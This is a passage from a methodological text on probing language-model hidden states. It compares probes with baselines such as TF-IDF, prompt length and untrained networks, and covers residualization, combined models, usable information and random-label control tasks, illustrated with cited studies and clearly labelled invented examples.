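The choice of baseline can also make a probe look more useful than it is. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11 in AUROC, but it beat a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by only 0.033. With 135 groups of questions, the smaller gap could be zero. Reporting only the TF-IDF comparison would have made the hidden states look much more valuable.

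Researchers can prevent this by naming the strongest baseline before they see the results, or by reporting all of them and comparing the probe with the best. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models represent something before they produce it, is stricter. It requires the probe to beat each of four baselines, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above zero for every gap. If too few test cases qualify, the result counts as insufficient, whether or not it favors the probe. A small study could fail this test even if the probe really is better, but the rule removes the temptation to choose a convenient baseline afterwards.

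### Where the practice comes from

Simple baselines were already part of probing when the method became popular in language research. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, tested what sentence embeddings contain with ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. They reported most of a staircase at the top of their main results. These are accuracies, in percent, for three of the tasks:

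| Predictor | Tense of the main verb | Depth of the syntax tree | Two adjacent words swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 50.0 | 17.9 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length | 56.5 | 18.1 | 50.6 |
| TF-IDF, single words | 77.7 | 24.1 | 49.5 |
| TF-IDF, including word pairs | 75.9 | 24.6 | 63.8 |
| Averaged word vectors | 89.1 | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| Encoder trained on English–German translation | 90.5 | 52.3 | 72.1 |

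On verb tense, the encoder scores 90.5%, but an average of word vectors reaches 89.1%, so the encoder's score alone is weak evidence of grammatical analysis. Conneau and colleagues explain that most sentences stick to one tense, and that in 95% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. A classifier can therefore get the answer without finding the main verb.

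Syntax-tree depth usually grows with sentence length, but Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences to remove that correlation, and the length baseline fell to chance. The encoder's 15-point lead over averaged word vectors is therefore more informative than its lead on tense.

The swapped-word task shows that scores need not rise with each step of the staircase. The averaged vectors score at chance because averaging discards word order, while the simpler word-pair baseline detects many swaps because they create unlikely pairs. The encoder scores 21 points above the averaged vectors but only 8 above the word-pair baseline, which is the fair comparison.

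The comparison falls short of later standards because the TF-IDF baselines used Naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, while the encoders' vectors went into a small neural network. Some of the performance gap may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the inputs.

The first studies of code models used fewer baselines. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) probed three code models on four tasks, with random guessing and BERT as baselines. They expected BERT, which was trained on English text, to do clearly worse than the code models. At predicting cyclomatic complexity, a task with ten possible answers, BERT scored 42.7%, CodeBERT 41.4%, and GraphCodeBERT, the best of the code models, 46.7%.

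Karmakar and Robbes suspected that the code models had learned less about code than expected. Alternatively, length may be enough to do much of the task, since long functions tend to have more branches. BERT's hidden states were the best of the four at predicting length, with 76.1% accuracy. A classifier trained on length alone would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

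Troshin and Chirkova came closer to a staircase. For each of eight tasks they chose "a simple but as strong as possible baseline", such as a regression on the number of tokens for syntax-tree depth, or TF-IDF for predicting a hidden variable name. The probes clearly beat most of these baselines, but not the one for the task most relevant to correctness, which was to tell apart 550 accepted and 384 wrong Python submissions to a single contest problem. A probe on PLBART-large, a code model with 400 million parameters, got 77.5% right, compared with 59% for always answering "accepted". However, all the probes scored very close to the TF-IDF baseline on this task.

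Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models capture little about the meaning of code beyond basic properties. Their result shows that the probes provided no good evidence of such understanding. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked it, because 934 submissions are few for training a probe and detecting a small lead. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the finding may not hold for recent ones.

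*INSPECT*, a larger suite of 15 tasks by Karmakar and Robbes (2023), criticises another of those baselines. One of Troshin and Chirkova's tasks is to predict whether a variable has been declared before its use, and always answering "yes" is right 90% of the time. CodeT5's accuracy of 98.6% is a real improvement on that, but readers could easily overrate it if they didn't see the two figures together. *INSPECT* avoids the problem by giving every class in a task the same number of examples.

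This time, Karmakar and Robbes also noticed the problem with length. When the probe predicted complexity as a number, a model could score deceptively well by giving all large functions a high value, so they had the probe predict the exact class instead. This change makes length less useful to the probe but doesn't show how useful it still is. Their baseline was again BERT, which may also use length, so even a clear win over it wouldn't show this either.

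### A real example from text

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, report one of the more complete recent staircases. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and trained probes to predict the emotion from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states, averaged over all tokens. They held out 800 descriptions for testing and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data.

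| Predictor | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |
| Probe on the token-embedding layer | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Chance | 10.0 |

Shuffling the labels tests what a probe can achieve without a real pattern to learn, and accuracy is then about the same as guessing. TF-IDF gets more than half the descriptions right. Many descriptions contain words that reveal the emotion: one labelled "afraid" begins with "I was scared", and one labelled "grateful" contains the word "thankful". The layer-11 probe scores 54 points above chance, but word counts account for up to 45 of those points, so comparing the probe only with chance could overstate what the model contributes.

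The embedding layer does no better than TF-IDF, and the two differ by one description out of 800. This makes sense because an average of token vectors and a list of token counts both ignore word order. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, averaged vectors did much better than counts, probably because the verbs in the test questions never appeared as main verbs in training. Word vectors help a classifier generalise to unfamiliar words, which matters less when the same everyday words appear in both the training and test sets.

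A probe on layer 11 gets 72 more test descriptions right than TF-IDF does. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the rules of comparison look sound, so the model's first eleven layers seem to make information available that word counts lack. This information could be how words combine to describe a situation. The study has no baseline built from another model's embeddings, so we don't know whether other models extract the same information from the text.

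The probe's advantage over TF-IDF in Bollepally and colleagues' study also varies widely between pairs of emotions. The probe distinguishes "furious" from "grateful" 98.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for TF-IDF. On "afraid" and "terrified" it scores 60.3%, slightly below TF-IDF's 61.4%. Similarly, a correctness probe for code could easily beat TF-IDF overall because it is good at spotting programs that crash, while doing no better than TF-IDF on programs that run but give a wrong answer.

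### An invented example for code

No study discussed here has reported all eight steps for code correctness, so this example uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like. A model writes ten candidates for each of 500 problems, and half of all candidates pass. The test set consists of 100 of the problems. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the code.

| Step | Pooled AUROC (invented) |
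|---|---|
| Probe on layer 20 | 0.84 |
| Probe on averaged token embeddings | 0.77 |
| Text embeddings from another model | 0.83 |
| Structural features | 0.68 |
| TF-IDF | 0.78 |
| Language and difficulty tier | 0.75 |
| Program length | 0.61 |
| Majority class | 0.50 |

These comparisons are easiest to interpret starting from the lowest baseline. The probe's lead over the majority class shows that the hidden states contain some information that predicts correctness. Its lead of 0.23 over length is large, and if the researchers had used a nonlinear model for length, they could fairly say that the probe detected more than the tendency of long programs to fail.

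A metadata baseline that uses only language and difficulty tier reaches 0.75 without any information about the individual programs. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing could therefore come from recognising hard problems. A study whose last baseline was length would have missed this possibility.

TF-IDF raises the score to 0.78. The extra 0.03 might come from the problem's wording, which can indicate difficulty more finely than three tiers do, or from the program's vocabulary. The probe is still 0.06 ahead, so these token counts alone don't explain its result.

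Structural features score only 0.68, lower than two of the steps below them. They include no information about the problem statement, which seems to matter a good deal in this dataset. Beating them by 0.16 is therefore not much of an achievement, and the researchers shouldn't make this their main comparison.

Text embeddings from another model reach 0.83. With only 100 test problems, a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance, so the researchers have no grounds to claim that the code-writing model contains information about its programs beyond what is in the text. The probe may still be the more practical choice, because the embedding model has to process every prompt and program separately.

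The token-embedding layer scores 0.77, and the probe's lead of 0.07 suggests that the model's layers add something to the bare tokens. But part of this lead could arise because the embedding baseline averages over all tokens, while the probe uses the hidden state of only one. To check, the researchers could average the layer-20 hidden states too. If that probe also reached about 0.84, the difference in pooling wouldn't explain the lead.

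Suppose instead that the text embeddings had scored 0.78. The probe would then lead every baseline by at least 0.06, and there would be a stronger case that it uses information specific to the code-writing model. The researchers would still need to check that the embedding model handles code well and didn't truncate the longer programs. They would also need to test a classifier that combines the text embeddings with the difficulty tier, length and structural features, because together these might match the probe's 0.84.

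## How much does a probe add once a simple baseline is taken into account?

The same probe can look strong or weak depending on how researchers measure its advantage over a baseline. They can subtract the strongest baseline's score from the probe's, or remove the baseline's signal from the hidden states and score a probe on what remains. They can also train one classifier on the baseline features and another on the same features plus the hidden states, and report the improvement.

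### The gap between the probe and the strongest baseline

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

gap = score(probe) − score(strongest baseline)

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports this gap in percentage points of accuracy. The study put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and probed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It then compared the probe's best layer with the strongest baseline built from the question alone:

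| What the probe predicts | Questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 784 | +2.4 |
| The same, only for facts from before the model's training cutoff | 296 | +3.0 |
| The same, only for obscure facts from before the cutoff | 153 | −2.5 |
| Whether the question concerns events after the cutoff | 784 | +3.0 |
| Whether the model refuses or gives a wrong answer | 549 | +7.4 |
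| The same, only for events after the cutoff | 393 | +9.6 |

The correctness gaps are too small to be strong evidence of a difference, since the probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds. They are small partly because the baseline given the most information had a label for each question's expected difficulty. This label alone is quite informative, since the model got 62% of the well-known facts right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those from after the cutoff.

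The refusal gaps are about four times the variation between folds, but the refusal probe had mostly detected the first word of the reply. The ten output tokens its weights favored most were all versions of the word "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". In a sample of 60 replies, all 30 refusals opened with a typical refusal token, as did 3 of the 30 wrong answers, so a rule based on the opening token would have classified 57 of the 60 correctly. None of the baselines could use that signal, because they had only the question.

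The size of a gap also depends on how many errors the baseline makes. The probe for events after the cutoff scored 98.2%, against 95.2% for the best baseline, which could use the year mentioned in the question. That 3-point gain removes more than half of the baseline's errors, while a gain from 70% to 73% would remove only a tenth.

A more serious weakness is that a gap compares only totals. If a probe and a baseline both detect half of the faulty programs, the gap is zero whether they detect the same half or opposite halves.

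### Residualization

Residualization removes a suspected shortcut from the hidden states before the probe uses them. Suppose the shortcut is prompt length, and xᵢ is the length of prompt i. For each dimension d of the hidden state, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the dimension from length, then subtracts the prediction:

residualᵢ,d = hᵢ,d − (a_d + b_d · xᵢ)

Here hᵢ,d is the value of dimension d for prompt i, and least-squares regression fits a_d and b_d separately for each of the 2,560 dimensions. On the data used for fitting, neither the residuals nor any weighted sum of them correlates with length, so a new probe trained on the residuals can't use a linear relationship with length.

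It may still be able to use length in other ways. In this invented example, one dimension of the hidden state is 1 for prompts of 400 tokens and 0 for shorter ones, so it holds nothing except information about length:

| Prompt length (hundreds of tokens) | Tests | Hidden dimension | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | passed | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
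| 3 | passed | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | failed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The failure has the highest residual, so a probe on the residuals ranks every pair correctly. Taking residuals removes only the linear relationship with length.

Residualization can also remove too much. Hard problems often have long statements, so subtracting the effect of length removes some of the hidden states' information about difficulty. If correct programs tend to come from short prompts, it can remove some information about correctness too. A drop in the score after residualization therefore doesn't measure how much the original probe relied on length.

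### Di Cicco's test of prompt length

Di Cicco's study of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks is the clearest use of residualization on a code-generating model. His probe used the prompt-final hidden state of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. These are his averages over 50 splits:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
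| Probe on the hidden state | 0.881 ± 0.008 |
| Probe after removing the linear effect of prompt length | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone, logistic regression | 0.657 ± 0.014 |

The residualized probe keeps about 90% of the original probe's advantage over guessing. It still scores 0.185 higher than the prompt-length baseline, so the hidden state contains predictive information beyond the linear effect of length.

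Removing only the linear effect of length can leave nonlinear traces in the residuals, but these can't explain a score of 0.842 by themselves. His nonlinear models of length did no better than logistic regression, so a probe that used only length would probably score no higher than 0.657, even if it could recover every prompt's exact length from the residuals. Nonlinear traces might still contribute when combined with other features.

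The larger problem is that he removed only prompt length and did not test LiveCodeBench's difficulty tiers. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so removing it leaves most of the information about difficulty. In the earlier invented example of easy and hard problems, difficulty alone gave an AUROC of 0.85, about what his probe scored after he removed length.

Di Cicco's figures also come from only one model. On PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found an average correctness gap of 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Answering questions isn't the same as writing code, but such a large difference between models of similar size suggests that Di Cicco's figures may not carry over to other models. The ± values don't cover this uncertainty, or the uncertainty from having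 only 444 tasks, because all 50 splits use the same model and tasks.

An earlier version of the paper reported higher AUROCs, 0.931 for the probe and about 0.720 for prompt length. The probe's current score of 0.881 is described as "leakage-free" in the current abstract, so the earlier one may have benefited from information about the test problems, for example through the choice of layer. The length baseline's score also fell, even though it has no layer to choose, so the labels or the set of attempts probably changed too.

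In the earlier version, Di Cicco used residualization again to study how the hidden state shifts when the model gets a chance to repair a failed program. Di Cicco compared 108 successful repairs with 138 failed ones and found a direction in the hidden states that separated them, with a magnitude of 14.22. After Di Cicco residualized against the growth in prompt length, the length of the failed program and the type of failure, the magnitude fell to 7.13, still well above the average of 3.77 with shuffled labels. But in the current abstract, Di Cicco says that successful repairs are too rare to answer the question. Residualization adjusts only for the covariates a researcher names, so it can't protect a result from other problems in the data.

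In that analysis, Di Cicco removed a covariate only if its average differed between successful and failed repairs. This rule is reasonable when the quantity of interest is a difference between averages, but it would be risky for choosing what to remove before training a classifier. For example, if repairs tend to fail on both very short and very long prompts, the average prompt length can be the same for successful and failed repairs even though length predicts the outcome.

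Removing every covariate a researcher can think of is also risky. With n examples, a covariate unrelated to the hidden states still removes about 1/n of their variance by chance. For the 246 repairs that is only 0.4% per covariate, but the loss would add up if someone residualized against 100 word counts.

### A combined model

A combined model leaves the hidden states as they are and measures how much they improve a classifier that already has the baseline features:

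gain = score(baseline features + hidden states) − score(baseline features)

Because this measure accounts for overlap, it can rank probes differently from the gap. Suppose there are four correct programs and four faulty ones, F1 to F4. Each predictor gives a high score to the faulty programs it detects and the same low score to all other programs. Ties count as half.

| Predictor | Faulty programs detected | AUROC |
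|---|---|---|
| Length | F1, F2 | 0.75 |
| Difficulty | F3 | 0.625 |
| Length and difficulty | F1, F2, F3 | 0.875 |
| Probe A | F1, F2, F3 | 0.875 |
| Probe B | F1, F4 | 0.75 |
| Length, difficulty and probe A | F1, F2, F3 | 0.875 |
| Length, difficulty and probe B | F1, F2, F3, F4 | 1 |

Probe A scores higher than either baseline alone but adds nothing when the two are combined. Probe B only matches the length baseline, but it raises the combined score from 0.875 to 1 because it detects a fault that both baselines miss. Someone who compared each probe with the best single baseline would pick probe A.

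When the gap and the gain use the same baseline features, the gain from an ideal combined classifier is at least as large as the gap, because that classifier can ignore the baseline features and so never scores below the probe. A probe that clearly beats a baseline containing all the suspected shortcuts must therefore add something to that baseline. Even a probe that ties with the baseline or loses to it may add a lot.

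Li and colleagues used this measure to detect errors in answers about cybersecurity, and a study of code could use the same design. Their baseline combined five blocks of features:

- the answer itself, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- generation signals, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers
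- the text of the prompt

The researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each of the five blocks, then another to combine the five scores. To include hidden states, they added a sixth score from a probe and changed nothing else. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the identifier task described earlier and on multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gap | Gain |
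|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | −0.045 | +0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | +0.009 | +0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | +0.045 | +0.060 |

Qwen's identifier probe has a high AUROC of 0.944 but adds almost nothing to the baseline. On multiple choice, Qwen's probe scores nearly the same as the baseline but adds three times as much to it as the gap between their scores would suggest. All four gains are probably real, since their 95% confidence intervals lie above zero.

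The gains on identifiers are tiny partly because a score of 0.989 leaves little room for improvement. For Qwen, adding the hidden states closes 14% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on identifiers and 16% on multiple-choice answers, even though the raw gains are 0.002 and 0.029. A team that only wants a good detector could skip the hidden states for identifiers, but the small raw gain alone is poor evidence that they contain less new information on that task.

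A weak baseline makes the gain look larger. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the final detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Reporting only the gain would therefore have made the weaker detector look better.

Leaving out text the model has already written causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Llama usually explained its choices at some length, but the original baseline included only the text of the option it chose. Adding the full response raised the baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 and cut the probe's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. For code, a baseline that omits the prompt or the comments could overstate a probe's gain in the same way.

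A small gain can also occur because the classifier fails to use information in the hidden states. Qwen's hidden states added 0.029 on multiple choice with logistic regression, but the same hidden states added only 0.0045 with a small neural network, and the confidence interval for that gain included zero. A trained combined model can score lower than one of its inputs alone, which an ideal model would not. In the test without generation signals, the hidden states alone scored 0.829 and the combined model scored 0.825.

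The measured gain also depends on how the final classifier receives the hidden states. In this design, it gets a single score from a probe trained separately from the baseline to predict errors. If length is the easiest way to predict errors, that score may mostly repeat the baseline, and a weaker but new signal could get lost. Giving the classifier the baseline features and the whole hidden state together avoids this, but the thousands of extra inputs make overfitting more likely.

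Like the gap and residualization, a combined model controls only for the shortcuts that the researcher includes. If the baseline includes length but not difficulty, hidden states that track difficulty will produce a gain.

### Can a hidden state contain more than the text?

All of these comparisons face an objection in principle. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded that probing may not be well founded.

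Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all programs pass, a program's result has an entropy of 1 bit, and a predictor that always gets it right would need to use 1 bit of information. The data-processing inequality holds that no calculation on X can increase this quantity. For any function f,

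I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The hidden states are computed from the text, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain any information that the text lacks. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that different texts always produce different hidden states. This is a mild assumption if the hidden states have unlimited precision, because two texts would then be extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same values. Under this assumption, the text could in principle be recovered from the hidden states, so the two contain exactly the same information.

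The prompt and the program together determine whether the program passes a given set of tests, which anyone can check by running it. A perfect classifier would therefore predict every label correctly from the text alone, so the hidden states would add nothing. On this view, a probe beats a text baseline only because the baseline's classifier isn't good enough.

A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better predictor gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, which contradicts the common preference for logistic regression.

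Their own experiments show why mutual information is an awkward target. They used neural-network probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from multilingual BERT, a text model whose vectors reflect each word's context. The baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText's, because they also identify the word. But the estimated gain from using BERT instead of fastText was negative in six languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText.

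Pimentel and colleagues explain that the true quantities are hard to estimate from a finite training set. The information was in BERT's vectors, but their probes couldn't extract it as well. They end by asking researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously, which is probably what most people who use probes already cared about.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of permitted predictors, which they call V. For a probing study, V might be all logistic regressions. They motivate the definition with the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power can decrypt the message, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

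The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true label after seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with not seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

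This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. When V is more limited, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and a calculation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

A small programming example shows the difference. Suppose a loop has to run n times. It can start at 0 and continue while `i < n`, or start at 1 and continue while `i <= n`. Swapping the conditions gives a loop that runs once too often or once too few:

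| Start | Condition | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `i < n` | yes |
| 1 | `i <= n` | yes |
| 0 | `i <= n` | no |
| 1 | `i < n` | no |

The start and the condition together determine the label, so if all four programs are equally common, the text has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. But neither feature predicts the label by itself, and no weighted sum of the two separates the correct programs from the faulty ones. A logistic regression on these features can do no better than assign every program a probability of 0.5, so the V-information is 0 bits.

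Now suppose a language model's layers compute whether the start and the condition match, and store the result in one dimension of the hidden state. The same kind of logistic regression can read the label from that dimension, so the V-information is 1 bit. The model has made a comparison that the classifier couldn't make, although the hidden state contains no information that wasn't already in the text.

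The comparison depends on the choice of V. If the researcher allowed decision trees, the text baseline would tie with the probe, because a tree that checks the start and then the condition would classify all four programs correctly from the text. The claim that the hidden state has more usable information than the text is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also names the classifier.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to baselines in *Conditional probing*. They reject Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that probing is meaningless, arguing that its goal was never to estimate mutual information. They also point out that the gap can understate what a representation adds to the baseline. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a baseline given only the word does well. A representation that identified the part of speech only for the ambiguous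 words would score below this baseline, even though those are the difficult cases.

Their solution is a combined model. They train one probe on the baseline features B together with the hidden state h, and another on B with zeros in place of h:

conditional score = score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

Since the hidden state needs to supply only what B lacks, it loses nothing for failing to repeat what B already contains. With log loss as the score, the result estimates the usable information that h adds to B:

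I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The gains in Li and colleagues' study follow the same logic, but they are differences in AUROC and can't be read as bits.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on two text models, with each word's context-free vector as the baseline. On ELMo, an older model with two contextual layers, the gap for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second, which suggests that the model loses grammatical information between the layers. The conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits, so half of the apparent loss came from the word's identity becoming harder to extract.

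In twelve-layer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the portion that wasn't available from the word alone persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the baseline did not change the pattern across layers. A study that uses the gap between probe and baseline to locate correctness information in a code model could wrongly conclude that this information decays in the later layers, if those layers retain what the model has computed about the program but lose information about its vocabulary.

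### What it means to beat the baseline

On this account, a probe that beats a text baseline shows that one kind of classifier can predict the label better from the hidden state than from that particular description of the text. The language model's layers have made the label easier to predict. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contains knowledge that can't be found in the text.

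How much a probe adds also depends on which features of the text the baseline uses. A probe can easily beat prompt length just because the hidden state reflects a few words that suggest a hard problem, even if the model hasn't analyzed the problem. The 0.224 lead of Di Cicco's probe over prompt length is consistent with this explanation.

In principle, a strong enough text baseline can always match the probe, because the language model and probe together are a function of the text. So a tie with a powerful embedding model doesn't prove that the hidden states are uninformative, but it undermines any claim that they hold special information.

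V-information describes the best predictor in the set, but a study has to find that predictor from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. The bound grows with the complexity of the permitted predictors and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. A logistic regression on length has two parameters, while one on Qwen3-4B's hidden state has 2,561. The second is much harder to estimate from 444 tasks, so a probe that fails to beat its baseline may have had too few examples.

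## What do random-label and random-network controls rule out?

Researchers train a probe on random labels to find out how much of its score on the real labels could come from memorisation. They can also keep the real labels and replace the language model with an untrained copy. Both controls are useful, but neither is a general test for shortcuts.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard version of the random-label test comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control has four steps:

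1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping common tags common.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy(real task) − accuracy(control task)

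The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. For words that never appeared in training, it can only guess. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

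The large neural network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but memorises far more of the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely lowers accuracy and makes the probe much more selective. Dropout, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training, doesn't help. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so logistic regression can memorise a good deal too.

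Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang also tested whether probes could find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task used only three possible rules per word, such as "always point to the first word". The large neural-network probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Comparing that figure with the 4.5 for parts of speech wouldn't mean much.

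### The objection from prompting

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, because the language model can't have represented random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with this reasoning. Instead of training a classifier on hidden states, they placed 200 trainable vectors before each sentence and adjusted them until GPT-2, with its own weights frozen, produced the right tag. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary ones, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

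| Probe | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, but the untrained-network control suggests that it learns the least by itself. On the untrained network, prompting scored 13.14% on the real tags, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the other two probes scored much higher.

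The prompting probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 74.48% to 7.66% when an untrained network replaced the trained one. Such a large drop suggests that accuracy on this control depends on the network as well as on the probe's own capacity. The probe evidently needed the trained network to make each word easy to recognise before it could memorise the word's tag.

Low selectivity can mean that the probe is powerful, or that the hidden states make word identity easy to use. It shows that the probe could have succeeded on the real task by memorising, but not that it did. The comparison with an untrained network isn't decisive either. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent the prompt from learning, in which case the low score is weak evidence of how much prompting could learn in a trained network.

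### Three controls that are easy to confuse

Papers sometimes call any test with random labels a "control task", and they sometimes use untrained networks for the same purpose. These controls test different things:

| Control | What stays the same | What a high control score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per group, such as per word | The hidden states and the groups | The probe can recognise the group and memorise its label |
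| Labels shuffled across all examples | The hidden states and the share of each label | Something in the procedure inflates scores |
| Untrained network | The text and the real labels | Simple features of the text predict the label, even after random layers |

Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in both the training and test sets. If every example has its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test set, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance there. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, gives each question a random answer letter and treats above-chance accuracy as a sign of probe capacity. If each question appears in only one fold, more capacity would not raise test accuracy above 25% except by luck, and "selectivity" is just accuracy minus chance.

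Untrained networks still carry a lot of information about the text. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on randomly initialised models did clearly better than a majority-class baseline, though far worse than probes on trained models. The probes on randomly initialised models were as accurate as probes on those models' embedding layers, which suggests that they relied on word identity.

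An untrained network can seem as good as a trained one when only probe accuracy is compared. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Linear probes got 96.6% of the real tags right with ELMo and 96.3% with the untrained network. Selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe could memorise words more easily with the untrained network. They conclude that the probe on ELMo relied less on word identity and more on something the model had learned.

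The choice of baseline can also change which layers seem informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained part-of-speech probes on BERT and on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. When the baseline was the random copies rather than random guessing, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better. Using many copies matters because a single copy might score unusually high or low by chance.

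*DeepCodeProbe* (2024) describes the same comparison for code, in which a probe is trained once on a code model's vectors and once on those of an untrained version. A large gap in performance would show that training the code model made the label easier to predict, but this could be because the model learned to represent which problems are hard rather than which programs are correct. A small gap is more damaging to the claim that the model represents correctness, because it suggests that the words or length of the text are enough to predict the label.

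### Why a probe that uses only length passes the shuffle

Suppose a model writes 500 short programs, of which 400 pass their tests, and 500 long ones, of which 100 pass. A probe detects only whether a program is short or long. Here is how it would do, on average, with the real labels and with two kinds of shuffled ones:

| Labels | Short programs labelled "passed" | Long programs labelled "passed" | AUROC |
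|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled across all programs | 250 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled only among programs of the same length | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |

Shuffling the labels across all programs breaks the link between correctness and the hidden states, and also the link between correctness and program length. The length probe therefore falls to chance, as a probe that detected correctness would. It passes the control with a selectivity of 0.30, although it can't distinguish a correct program from a faulty one of the same length.

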